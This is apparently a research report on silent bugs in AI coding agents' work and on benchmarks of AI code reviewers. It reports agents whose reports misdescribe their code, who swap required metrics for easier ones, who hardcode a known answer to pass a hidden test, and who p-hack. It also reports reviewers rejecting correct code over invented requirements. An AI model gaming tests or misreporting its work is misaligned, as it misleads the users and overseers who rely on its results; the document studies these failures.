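Stronger models also produce work that differs from its description. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight agents, including Claude Opus 4.8, on 100 research tasks from seven scientific fields. Another agent then searched the code, logs and reports for 45 kinds of failure. In 72% of the 800 runs, the code did not match the method in the report. In 68%, the agent had replaced the required metric with one that was easier to satisfy. Crashes and other engineering faults made up only 8% of the failures found.

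One task was to learn from examples how to solve a type of equation. The accompanying notes happened to state the exact solution for one case, so the agent submitted this:

```python
X_test = g["X_test"].ravel()
pred = np.sin(np.pi * X_test)
```

The code never reads the training data, but its error is close to zero, so it would pass a hidden accuracy test. It is wrong only because the task was to learn from data, and the same two lines would be useless for any other equation.

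The most common failure, seen in 82.5% of the runs, was that the agent described a critical flaw when it reviewed its own work but left its conclusion unchanged. In one case, the agent found that its baseline, the simpler method it was comparing against, was broken. The repair would have taken one line, but the report still opened with the comparison. Patel and colleagues found that agents can usually repair a defect once someone describes it, but here the agents could finish the task without acting on their own reviews.

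These percentages depend on how strict the judging agent was. It found about 16 failures per run and agreed fairly well with human experts on the 50 runs they checked. But nobody used it to judge human research in the same way, and published papers might also show many mismatches between code and text.

An agent's choice of analysis can be just as unpredictable. P-hacking means trying many statistical analyses and reporting one that happens to look significant. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), leading agents refused to p-hack in one setting but did so in up to 100% of their analyses in another. A few careful runs on one project are therefore weak evidence that an agent will be careful on the next.

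### How researchers checked rewritten scientific code

Silent bugs are easier to find when an older program already gives the right answers. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a 2026 field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues from OpenAI and academia, describes eight projects in which coding agents repaired, sped up or rewrote research software, mostly for biology. In seven of them, people put most of their effort into checking the result.

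The strictest check required the output to match the original program's byte for byte. This works when a change should affect only speed. In other projects, small rounding differences are normal, so the researchers set a tolerance in advance. One team used AI agents to move MHCflurry, a neural network that predicts which protein fragments the immune system will detect, from TensorFlow to PyTorch. The agents changed nearly 10,000 lines. The new version loaded the old weights, and its predictions matched the original's within small tolerances.

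Another team rewrote STAR, which finds where fragments of genetic sequence belong in a genome. The new program matched the old one on 99.8% of 10,000 yeast fragments. An expert still has to judge whether the 20 or so differences matter. Several teams also found that real data exposed unusual cases that small artificial datasets had missed.

The most instructive bug was in a rewrite of bayesm, a statistics package. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* reports that in one method the agent had inverted a control parameter, so that the program used, for example, 1/4 where the user had asked for 4. A separate error in the calculation got past the tests that compared the new program's results with the old one's. A simulation test finally exposed it, and works as follows:

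1. Draw a true value at random from the range that the method assumes.
2. Generate artificial data from that value.
3. Run the method on the data, which gives a large set of plausible values.
4. Record how many of these are below the true value.
5. Repeat this thousands of times.

If the method is correct, every rank comes up about equally often. The faulty version produced some ranks too often and others too rarely, although any single run looked reasonable. This kind of test doesn't require an older program, so it is also useful for new pipelines. However, it requires a method that reports a range of plausible values, which most neural networks don't do.

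Contributors also learned not to rely on an agent's opinion of its own work. Philip Ewels, who led the rewrite of a set of quality-control tools, built a separate set of tests and never let the models judge their own accuracy. The field report can't give an error rate because it covers a few finished projects, described by the people who ran them. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that such projects succeed.

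### Errors in human research

Human researchers make many of the same mistakes. Roth reports that Kapoor and Narayanan's survey of published research had found leakage in 648 papers from 30 scientific fields by mid-2024. An earlier version had 329 papers from 17 fields. These are counts of known cases, so they don't show how common leakage is. *scicode-lint* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of machine learning on brain scans in which 45% of the studies had used procedures consistent with leakage.

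Nobody found training on test data in the 40 runs by AI scientists, but this doesn't show that AI is more careful than the brain-scan researchers. Luo and colleagues gave the systems data that was already divided into training, validation and test sets, whereas the brain-scan researchers presumably had to divide their own data, which is where much leakage begins. In PostTrainBench, where the agents had to find their own data, one agent had contamination flags in about one run in seven.

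Human researchers also often fail to reproduce published results. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a researcher who, in one long effort, tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162 (64%). The best agent in RECLAIM managed only 15% without code, but the papers and the standard of success were different.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares how many silent bugs people and AI introduce in the same pipeline task. PaperBench comes closest. Machine learning PhDs and PhD students attempted three of its papers, and the best of three attempts scored 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for o1. Agents have improved a great deal since those results from early 2025. The score also measures how much of a paper someone reproduced, so leaving out an experiment for lack of time lowers it, just as a wrong loss function does.

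*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes another study, in which an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had the same starting point as two human teams. Experts rejected both of the agent's papers, but the rejections don't show how many bugs each side's code contained. The ratio $k$ of AI to human defect rates in machine learning pipelines is therefore unknown, and could be above or below 1.

A direct experiment would give the same written tasks, data, computing time and deadline to three groups: people working alone, people using agents, and agents working alone. Some datasets would contain realistic traps, such as records from the same patient in both the training and test sets, a column that reveals the answer, or a subset with a misleading name. Each participant would submit the code, the trained model and a prediction of the model's score on new data.

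The organizers would then measure every model on data that no participant had seen. A score far below expected would point to leakage or selection by test score. This test would miss bugs that make a model worse without making its score misleading, such as the faulty averaging of losses described earlier. To find those, the organizers could replace one part of a pipeline at a time with a trusted version and see whether the result changes. Experts who don't know who wrote the code would decide whether each difference is a bug or a reasonable choice.

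The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 30% of human pipelines and 45% of AI pipelines contain a silent bug, so that $k$ is roughly 1.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the organizers would need about 160 pipelines from each group. They would also need many different tasks, because 160 attempts by one agent at the same task would often repeat the same mistake. If AI reviewers examined the pipelines before the experts did, the organizers could also measure what share of the bugs the AI reviewers caught.

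## Benchmarks that ask AI reviewers to find known bugs

To measure what share of bugs AI reviewers catch, researchers need code whose bugs are already known. Most take it from project histories, where a later fix reveals an earlier mistake. The best reviewers now find well over half of such bugs. Researchers are much less certain how many of the reviewers' other comments are false alarms, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in real code.

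### From a bug fix to a test

Early studies scored a model's comment by how closely its wording matched a human reviewer's comment on the same code, so a model that described the right bug in different words could score badly. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (ICML 2025) is part of a move away from this method. Its system reviews a whole pull request instead of a short snippet, selects the related code the model needs to see, and is evaluated on how well it finds defects.

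A typical benchmark now works as follows:

1. Find a bug fix in a project's history.
2. Trace the repaired lines back to the pull request that introduced them.
3. Give the AI reviewer that pull request without saying that it contains a bug.
4. Compare each of the reviewer's comments with a description of the bug. Another language model, called the judge, usually does this.
5. Compute recall and precision, treating the known bugs as the only real ones.

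One example in *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) comes from Django, whose code for turning web addresses into links should leave any punctuation after the address outside the link:

```python
trail = middle[len(stripped):] + trail
middle = middle[:len(stripped) - len(middle_unescaped)]
```

`middle` is the address as written in the page's source, where `&lt` stands for `<`. `middle_unescaped` is the same address with such codes replaced by the real characters, and `stripped` is `middle_unescaped` without its final punctuation. If the address ends in `&lt!`, the first line copies `lt!` to the text after the link, but the second removes only the `!` from the link, so the page shows a stray `lt`. The code uses a length measured in one string to cut another, which works whenever the two strings are equally long. A reviewer gets credit only for a comment that identifies this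 mistake.

### CR-Bench

The first version of this benchmark, *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March. Its bugs come from SWE-bench, of which SWE-bench Verified is a subset. The researchers kept a reported problem only if the lines its fix repaired traced back to exactly one pull request. A language model then removed problems it classified as impossible for a reviewer to have prevented. This left 584 of the 2,294 problems in SWE-bench and 174 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers checked the smaller set by hand and used it for their experiments.

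The filter's instructions are to check whether the fix repairs a bug that an earlier change might have introduced. This removes requests for new features, but it doesn't establish that a careful reader could have seen the bug in the pull request, so some of the bugs that reviewers missed may have been practically impossible to find there.

The judge gives each comment one of three labels. A bug hit identifies the known bug, a valid suggestion makes some other reasonable point, and noise is wrong or unhelpful. With $H$, $S$ and $N$ as the numbers of each, the benchmark's two measures of comment quality are

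$$\text{usefulness} = \frac{H+S}{H+S+N} \qquad\qquad \text{signal-to-noise ratio} = \frac{H+S}{N}.$$

The ratio and the usefulness percentage contain the same information. A ratio of 5.11 means 5.11 useful comments for each useless one, so usefulness is 5.11 / 6.11, or 84%.

Pereira and colleagues tested two reviewer designs. The single-shot reviewer reads the diff and the description once. The Reflexion reviewer also gets its own review back, with instructions to look for bugs it missed.

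| Reviewer (March 2026) | Recall | Precision | Usefulness | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2, single-shot | 27.0% | 3.6% | 83.6% | 5.11 |
| GPT-5-mini, single-shot | 18.4% | 3.5% | 74.3% | 2.89 |
| GPT-5.2, Reflexion | 32.8% | 5.1% | 66.1% | 1.95 |
| GPT-5-mini, Reflexion | 27.6% | 3.2% | 47.7% | 0.91 |

The low precision figures are a poor measure of the reviewers, because each pull request has only one listed bug. The first row implies about 1,320 comments on 174 pull requests, or between seven and eight each. If GPT-5.2 had found every listed bug with the same number of comments, its precision would still have been only 13%. Usefulness overstates the reviewers' performance, because it gives a suggestion about style the same credit as a serious bug. The share of comments that report real defects is probably between the two figures.

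In the first version, from March, a second look (Reflexion) found more bugs but also produced more noise. The second version, from November, tested four models with three judges. Reflexion raised recall for every model, but this time usefulness also rose. With the same judge model as in March, GPT-5.2's usefulness rose from 82% to 90%, whereas in March it had fallen from 84% to 66%. The apparent trade-off between recall and usefulness may therefore have come from details of the first experiment.

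The best recall in November was still only 33.7%, for GPT-5-mini with Reflexion, and GPT-5.2 with Reflexion reached 33.0%. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found 8.1% of the known bugs, although the judges considered 78% of its comments useful. A team that only checked whether the comments seemed sensible would not discover how many bugs this reviewer missed.

### Results with newer models

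CR-Bench underestimates current reviewers because its strongest model is from 2025 and its reviewers can't run code or use other tools, except possibly Gemini Code Assist, whose design is secret. The October 2026 paper *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, whose results for human and model reviewers appeared earlier, uses CRBugBench, a benchmark without these limits. It has 1,000 tasks from 98 GitHub projects in five programming languages. A human reviewer had raised the bug before the merge in half of the tasks, and people found it later in the rest. The AI reviewer gets the whole project as it stood at the time and can search it and run code.

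CRBugBench's main score counts a bug as found only if the reviewer reports it in its first five comments. By this measure, the best recall rose from 47.7% in February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, to 71.9% in July, with Claude Opus 5. Much of the gap between these scores and those in CR-Bench seems to come from the different models tested. GPT-5-mini found 33.4% of the CRBugBench bugs that people had discovered after the code was merged, almost the same as its best score in CR-Bench, while Opus 5 found 64.2%.

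Recall also depends on how many comments count. Opus 5's recall is 42% if only the first comment counts and 77% if the first ten do. CRBugBench doesn't measure precision. Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and the benchmark checks only whether one of them identified the known bug, not whether the others were correct. A reviewer could therefore reach 71.9% recall and still waste a lot of developers' time with incorrect comments.

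Reviewers that missed a bug had usually opened the file containing it. Six leading models opened the faulty file in 96% of runs and commented on it in 80%, but identified the bug in only 56%. In one task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition. A code comment and the pull request's description both described what the condition was supposed to do, and the models took this as evidence that the code did it. Running the code might have exposed some of these mistakes, but the reviewers ran code in only about 8% of their steps.

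Reviewers caught bugs that were visible in the diff more often than bugs that required other files, knowledge of the project or a test run. The odds were 2.6 times as high, after adjusting for factors such as the size of the change. Reviewers also did worse on long changes and on bug fixes, perhaps because they mainly checked whether the fix worked.

### When the answer key is incomplete

Measuring a reviewer's precision requires a list of all the real defects in the code, which no benchmark based on real code has. If a set of changes contains ten real defects but the answer key lists only four, correct reports of the other six count as false positives.

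| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Comments | 8 | 4 |
| Real defects found | 6 | 3 |
| Of these, listed in the key | 3 | 3 |
| True precision | 75% | 75% |
| Measured precision | 38% | 75% |
| True recall | 60% | 30% |
| Measured recall | 75% | 75% |

Reviewer A found twice as many defects as B, and the same share of its reports were correct. But the benchmark gives them the same recall and gives B twice the precision, because it counts three of the real defects A found as false alarms. If every defect in the key is real, measured precision equals true precision multiplied by the share of the reviewer's valid findings that the key contains. For A, this is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Measured recall is too high in this example because the defects in the key were easier to find than the rest.

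*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many valid findings can be missing from an answer key based on human reviews. The team collected 200 pull requests from 50 projects in ten languages and extracted 391 valid comments from the original human reviews. Six language models then reviewed the same changes. Eighty software engineers checked 2,145 of the models' comments, at least two engineers per comment, and the team added 1,114 to the key. The final key has 1,505 comments, so about three-quarters of the valid findings would have counted as false alarms under the original key.

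Precision was still low with the larger key. In results from early 2026, GPT-5.2 reading only the change and its description found 47% of the listed issues, but 7% of its comments matched one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 working as an agent in Claude Code had 40% precision and 10% recall. Supplying more code didn't always help. When a search program gave Sonnet 4.5 three similar-looking pieces of code from the project, its recall fell from 43% to 36% and its precision from 8.7% to 5.8%.

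The larger answer key introduces a new bias, because all five models in the evaluation had helped to write it and their earlier findings count as correct answers. A bug that the human reviewers and all six models missed is not in the key, so missing it again does not lower a model's score. AACR-Bench is therefore good evidence that ordinary keys are incomplete, but weaker evidence about what share of all bugs a model finds.

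An answer key compiled by experts has similar gaps. The company Martian ranks other firms' review tools using 50 pull requests with 136 expert-labelled issues. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports 41 concerns that at least three independent families of tools raised but the key omitted. Agreement among tools doesn't prove that a concern is valid, but new attempts to label the same 50 pull requests also kept finding real issues that earlier attempts had missed. Six of the listed issues were not found by any of 20 tools.

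### How much depends on the judge

A reviewer's score also depends on which model judges its comments. In CR-Bench-v2, the three judges read the same comments from single-shot GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.4 rated 96% of them useful, Claude Sonnet 4.5 75%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash 37%. The judges were instructed to label a comment as noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. They differed much less on whether a comment had found the known bug, with recall between 21% and 26%.

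People also disagree about usefulness. When three developers labelled 60 comments, any two of them agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments. Claude's label matched the majority 72% of the time. In CRBugBench, three models judge only whether a comment describes the known bug, and the majority vote decides. On 40 samples, these votes agreed almost perfectly with human labels. Recall of a known bug is therefore more trustworthy than any score for the usefulness of the other comments.

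*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) scores AI reviews with tests instead of a judge. The tests are based on human review comments and fail on the original code. A coding agent revises the code using the AI review, and the review succeeds if the tests then pass. This avoids disputes about wording, but the result also depends on the coding agent, which could misunderstand a good comment or fix the bug without help from the review.

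### Memorized bugs and undiscovered bugs

Most benchmark bugs come from public projects, so a model's training data may include both the bug and its fix. The model could then recall the fix without having to find the mistake. CR-Bench is especially vulnerable to this. OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after leading models reproduced some of its official fixes word for word.

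CRBugBench includes 800 more tasks from two private repositories at a large company, added to test models on bugs they could not have memorized. Recall was up to 25.5 percentage points lower on these tasks than on the public ones. Memorization may explain part of the drop, but the private repositories were also much larger, and only 23% of their bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46% of the public ones. This difference in visibility accounted for about a fifth of the gap.

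These benchmarks include only bugs that somebody has found. Opus 5 did worse on the bugs that people found only after the merge, and it would probably do even worse on those that nobody has noticed yet, including many silent bugs.

The benchmarks also provide little evidence of how well AI reviewers check AI-written machine learning code. The bugs in CR-Bench come from 11 established Python projects. More than a third are from Django, and scikit-learn is the only machine learning library among the projects. SWE-bench predates the widespread use of coding agents, so people wrote nearly all of this code. A reviewer's recall could be higher or lower on models' mistakes than on people's.

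### How scoring changes the winner

Greptile, which sells an AI reviewer, assembled the 50 pull requests that Martian uses. It listed one bug in each and counted only whether a tool found it, so extra comments did not lower the score. Augment, a competitor, added more issues to the answer key and also measured precision, and Martian then revised the key again. Qodo's *AI Code Review Benchmarks* gives a catch rate of 82% for Greptile's version. In Martian's version, the median commercial tool had a recall of 47% and a precision of 45%. These results differ in what they measure as well as in the tools and versions tested.

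To rank tools by one number, Martian combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in a score called $F_\beta$:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

At $\beta = 1$, precision and recall count equally. A smaller $\beta$ favours precision and a larger one favours recall. Martian also has an online ranking, based on whether developers act on a tool's comments in public pull requests. The ranking results below cover 11 tools in March and April 2026.

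| Tool | Precision | Recall | Rank by $F_{0.5}$ | Rank by $F_1$ | Rank by $F_2$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cubic | 76% | 47% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Greptile | 73% | 37% | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Cursor | 69% | 35% | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Sourcery | 58% | 47% | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| CodeRabbit | 55% | 50% | 8 | 2 | 1 |

CodeRabbit ranks eighth or first, depending on how much a missed issue matters compared with an unwanted comment. Companies can therefore all advertise good results from the same benchmark. CodeRabbit announced it was first by $F_1$. Eisenkot (2026) reported in *Baz #1 in Precision in independent Code Review Bench* that Baz was first by precision. Kilo was first among open-source tools, and Qodo said it led "when it counts" while ranking second overall. These claims can all be true, but each company chose the comparison that suited it.

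Companies have even more freedom when they design the test themselves. Qodo came first in its own benchmark and Augment in its own, and Zhang and colleagues at Martian cite another vendor's review, which found that every company that publishes a benchmark wins it. A company can win without cheating, because if it thinks a certain kind of bug is important, it will probably both build its product to find that kind and include many examples in its test. Martian doesn't rank a product of its own, but its paper has one co-author each from Greptile and Augment, whose tools it ranks.

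The choice of score can also make a smaller model look better than a larger one. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested two Claude models on Martian's 50 pull requests. The smaller Haiku 4.5 found 56 of the 136 issues with 172 comments, while Sonnet 4.6 found 30 with 85. Sonnet was slightly more precise (35% against 33%), but Haiku had a higher $F_1$ (36% against 27%) because it commented twice as often, which some teams may not want.

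Eleven tools appear in both of Martian's rankings. Their order by precision was fairly similar in the two rankings (correlation 0.69), but their order by $F_1$ was almost unrelated (−0.05). Precision therefore seems to carry over from one test to another better than a combined score like $F_1$ does, although 11 tools are too few to say how much better.

### Do different models find different bugs?

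If models from different companies missed different bugs, a team could catch many more by using several. Zhang and colleagues at Martian tested three combinations of OpenAI and Anthropic models in the same review program. Each combination found 48 of the 136 listed issues, but not the same 48, since the number they found differed on 34 of the 50 pull requests. However, two runs of one model also differ, so these results don't show that the model family caused the difference.

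CRBugBench is a better test because it compares a mixed group of models with repeated reviews by one model. Both setups start with GPT-5.6 Sol and use an agent to merge the separate reviews into one list. The figures are averages over the bugs found before and after the merge.

| Reviews combined | Recall in first five comments |
|---|---:|
| One by GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3% |
| Three by GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.8% |
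| Three by a mix of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.8% |
| Five by GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.0% |

Combining reviews from different models was no better than combining repeated reviews from one model. Three reviews cost about three and a half times as much as one and gained two to four points. The mixed group's final list was shorter than the list from three reviews by one model, so the merging agent may have discarded some correct findings, and the three models together may have found more than 59.8%.

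A single review by Opus 5 did better than any of these combinations, at 71.9%. Replacing an older model with Opus 5 also lost few of the older model's successes, at most 1.2% according to the paper, while some other replacements lost as much as 8.9%. This suggests that weaker models add little to the strongest one. It also fits Song's experiment with Claude and GPT-5.4, where the second model may have helped because it was a better reviewer.

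*Code Review Agent Benchmark* reports that AI tools often comment on different aspects of a change than human reviewers do. In CRBugBench, people were relatively better at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, while models were better at catching severe bugs and those that make software unreliable. For the bugs that matter most for this report, a human reviewer may therefore add less to a strong model than the overall difference in their comments suggests.

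## Experiments that ask AI reviewers whether code is correct

The benchmarks in the previous section score a reviewer on whether it names a known bug, and mostly don't count its other comments. But a team that lets an AI reviewer approve or block a merge needs it to decide whether the finished code is correct, and models do much worse at this. Half the code in BOBA-Bench, a benchmark from November 2026, was wrong, and ten recent models judged it correctly 53% of the time.

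### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied what happens when nobody checks an agent's work between requests. They took 280 stretches of history from 140 open-source Python projects and divided each into a chain of 20 consecutive requests. A language model wrote each request's description from the tests that the project's developers had added at that point, which also served as the hidden tests. Models from three companies had to agree that each description gave enough information to pass the tests, and the developers' own code had to pass every test at every step.

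An agent works through the 20 requests on its own copy of the project. Each request starts a new conversation, so the agent doesn't remember the earlier ones, and nobody tells it whether its last change was right. A chain is complete if the final code passes all the hidden tests. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI attempted every chain eight times. On average they completed 51% of the chains, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5.

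Cuadron and Gupta lead with a fall in the agents' completion rate, from about 95% of requests when each one starts from correct code to 51% of 20-request chains. Much of that fall is expected because the chance of a mistake grows with each request. An agent that gets each request right 95% of the time, independently, will finish 20 without a mistake in only $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of attempts. The agents did this in about 40% of attempts, and they completed 51% of the chains because they sometimes repaired a mistake before the end.

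The failure rate on the request right after a mistake is better evidence that mistakes spread. Cuadron and Gupta restored projects to points where an agent had unknowingly submitted wrong code, then gave the agent the next request. Those requests might have been harder, so three of the models also attempted them starting from the developers' correct code. The table counts only failures of the new request's own tests.

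| Model | Failures after a correct request | Failures after an unnoticed mistake | Failures on those same requests, starting from the developers' code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

Harder requests explain part of the increase for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The remaining difference is 9 to 19 points, though Fable 5's could be due to chance. Agents rarely recovered from mistakes, and only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again.

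AI authorship itself did little harm. When an agent's earlier code had passed all its hidden tests, models handled the next request almost as well on that code as on human code. The gap averaged one percentage point across eleven models and never exceeded 3.6 points. This result applies only to AI-written code that someone has already verified, and the agents could retry each request until their code passed.

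### How the agents missed their mistakes

In 44% of the chains that went wrong, the agent's first failure broke something that had worked before, usually something the agent had built for an earlier request.

One case comes from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 was to add three decorators, labels that a programmer writes above a function to change how the program treats it. Each one, such as `@app.argument`, had to register the function as a command on its own. Request 9 was to make the decorators work when stacked on one function.

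GPT-5.6 Sol checked the project's history and found that the previous commit had added the decorators. It concluded that there was no earlier behavior to preserve, and rewrote two of the decorators so they no longer registered a command when used alone. The new feature worked and the visible application tests passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 now failed. Four other models failed the same two tests, while five got the request right.

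The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but passing those tests was almost no evidence that a submission would pass the new request's hidden tests. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions.

Some of the failures may not be the agents' fault. AI judges classified 4,787 of them and traced 795, about one in six, to hidden tests that were stricter than the description or conflicted with it. The completion rates are therefore probably somewhat too low, although nobody checked the judges' labels by hand.

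### Judging matched pairs

For the review experiment, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong changes by each of the ten models. They paired each with a correct change the same model had made in another attempt at the same request. Every model then judged all 2,180 changes without being told which model had written them. The reviewer worked in a fresh copy of the project and could write and run tests. It had up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of running time, but no access to the hidden tests.

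| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs where it rejected only the wrong change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
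| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

Seven of the reviewers accepted nearly everything. The three OpenAI models were much stricter, but they rejected correct code almost as often as wrong code. GPT-6 Astra rejected 60% of the wrong changes and 58% of the correct ones. These figures imply that it gave both changes in a pair the same verdict about 84% of the time, so its verdicts seem to have depended more on the request than on the code.

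Opus 5.5 did best. It gave the two changes in a pair different verdicts in less than a quarter of the pairs, and when it did, it was right about five times in six. If 10% of a team's changes were wrong and Opus 5.5 reviewed them all with these error rates, 8.5% of the changes it accepted would be wrong, and about three-quarters of those it rejected would be correct. With GPT-6 Astra as the reviewer, 9.7% of the accepted changes would be wrong, almost the same as without review.

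Being able to run code made little difference. The reviewers' own tests ran the code in at least 94% of reviews, but they failed on the wrong change and passed on the correct one in at most 13% of pairs. When four models wrote tests from the descriptions alone, the developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of the test suites.

Unfair hidden tests can't explain such poor results. Even if a sixth of the supposedly wrong changes were actually fine and Opus 5.5 accepted all of them, it would still have accepted about 72% of the changes that were really wrong.

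The wrong changes were probably harder to judge than average, because the agents that wrote them had already tested nearly all of them. This makes the experiment a good test of what review adds after an agent has checked its own work, but it may underestimate how well the same reviewers would do on less carefully tested code. Cuadron and Gupta also limit their conclusion to reviewers given the information provided in the experiment. A reviewer might also have the discussion behind a request or a user's report of a failure, and the experiment didn't measure how much that would help.

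### Reviewing their own code

The OpenAI models were far less strict with their own code, but no more accurate at judging it. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong changes, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong changes. They also rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct changes, compared with 45% to 61% of other models'. Opus 5.5 showed a smaller difference, accepting 91% of its own wrong changes and 75% of other models'. For four of the other reviewers, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

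The reviewers weren't told which changes were their own, although they may have recognized their own style. A simpler explanation is that a model interprets a description the same way when it reviews code as when it writes it. If so, it will judge its own code correct even when it has misread the description.

Self-review can still be useful, and it helped Claude Opus 5 avoid some later defects in Foresight-SWE. Using a different model as the reviewer won't necessarily work better. In the contest-problem experiment by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 repaired no more of Claude's faulty solutions than Claude did.

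*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) found almost no tendency for models to favour their own code. Eight models judged 2,686 Java and Python functions, most of them written by the same models. Only GPT-4-turbo rated its own code higher than other models' code by more than chance would explain, and the effect was negligible. These models are now several generations old, and most of them could barely do the task.

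Crupi and colleagues also report that models underrate human code. This is partly because the researchers kept only human functions that passed the tests, so a judge could be wrong about them only by rejecting them. Among correct Java functions, GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of those written by people, compared with 28% overall. But people had solved every problem in the set, while the models' correct functions covered only the problems that the models could solve. The human functions may therefore have been harder to judge because they included solutions to harder problems, rather than because people wrote them.

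### Mistakes that models share

The ten models in BOBA-Bench tended to fail in the same places. On the first attempt, all ten failed the same 44 of the 280 chains and completed the same 46. If the models had failed independently, both numbers would have been below one. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures came at the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% if the positions had been unrelated.

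Some of this overlap comes from unfair tests, which every model is likely to fail. Some requests are also harder than others, and this alone can produce a strong correlation, as the earlier arithmetic of correlated misses shows. But the cleo example shows that models from different companies can also make the same specific mistake. These figures are for writing code rather than reviewing it, though a model that would have made the same mistake as the author is presumably less likely to notice it in review.

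### Models that reject correct code

In other experiments, AI reviewers were too strict, unlike most BOBA-Bench reviewers, which were too lenient. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) took more than 700 short Python tasks from three older benchmarks, including HumanEval, and paired a correct solution to each with a faulty one. Five models had to decide from the task description whether each solution was correct, without running it. The researchers used three prompts. In one they asked only for a yes or no, in another they also asked for an explanation, and in the longest they asked for an explanation and a corrected version if the answer was no. The table gives the results for HumanEval.

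| Model | Correct code rejected, verdict only | Correct code rejected, with explanation | Correct code rejected, with explanation and fix | Wrong code accepted, verdict only | Wrong code accepted, with explanation and fix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% | 9% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 34% | 36% | 2% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 87% | 84% | 17% | 6% |
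| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 7% | 5% |

All five models rejected more correct code with the longest prompt than with the shortest, which Jin and Chen call overcorrection. The prompt's wording may have encouraged this. With the longest prompt, the model had to give its verdict first, so it couldn't use its written explanation to reach the verdict. It also had something to explain and repair only if its answer was no.

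The models mostly rejected correct code for supposed errors in what it did, not for its style. In 48% of cases, they claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the code would fail. In another 14%, they invented a requirement, and in 13% they reported a nonexistent boundary error, such as a loop that stops one step early. Requiring reviewers to supply a failing input before rejecting code would target the largest group directly, though Jin and Chen didn't test this.

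The models' explanations didn't always match their verdicts. When GPT-4o contradicted itself, it usually rejected code that its explanation described as correct. When Gemini did, it usually accepted code after describing a defect in it, so a team that read only Gemini's verdicts would miss some defects it had found.

Jin and Chen also checked whether models rejected faulty code for the right reason. On HumanEval, Claude's explanation matched the recorded type of bug in 65% of its correct rejections, and GPT-4o's in 59%. These figures may understate how well the models understood the bugs. In the paper's example of a mismatch, the loop in a digit-counting function stops when a number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model pointed to that condition, but its explanation counted as wrong because it described the bug as missing logic instead of a wrong value.

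### Causes of missed bugs

Crupi and colleagues examined a sample of cases in which the eight models they tested had accepted a faulty function. In 37% of these, the model missed wrong behavior, such as the absence of a check that the description explicitly required. In 32%, the model lacked information about other code in the project that a correct solution had to use. In 27%, the error was due to an ambiguous description.

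Access to the whole project would help with the second cause, but probably not enough to make the verdicts reliable. When the researchers repeated their analysis on functions that didn't depend on the rest of a project, the models did no better overall. The reviewers in BOBA-Bench had access to the whole project and still accepted most of the wrong code.

When models rejected correct functions, the most common cause (33%) was that they criticized something that wasn't there, such as a code statement the function didn't contain or a failure to meet a requirement it had met.

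### Why the studies disagree about leniency

Most of the BOBA-Bench reviewers accepted nearly all the wrong code they were shown, while the models tested by Jin and Chen rejected nearly all the wrong code and much of the correct code too. The type of bug probably explains much of the difference. Many of the faulty solutions in Jin and Chen's study contain a bug that somebody planted in working code, whereas those in BOBA-Bench contain mistakes that agents made and failed to notice.

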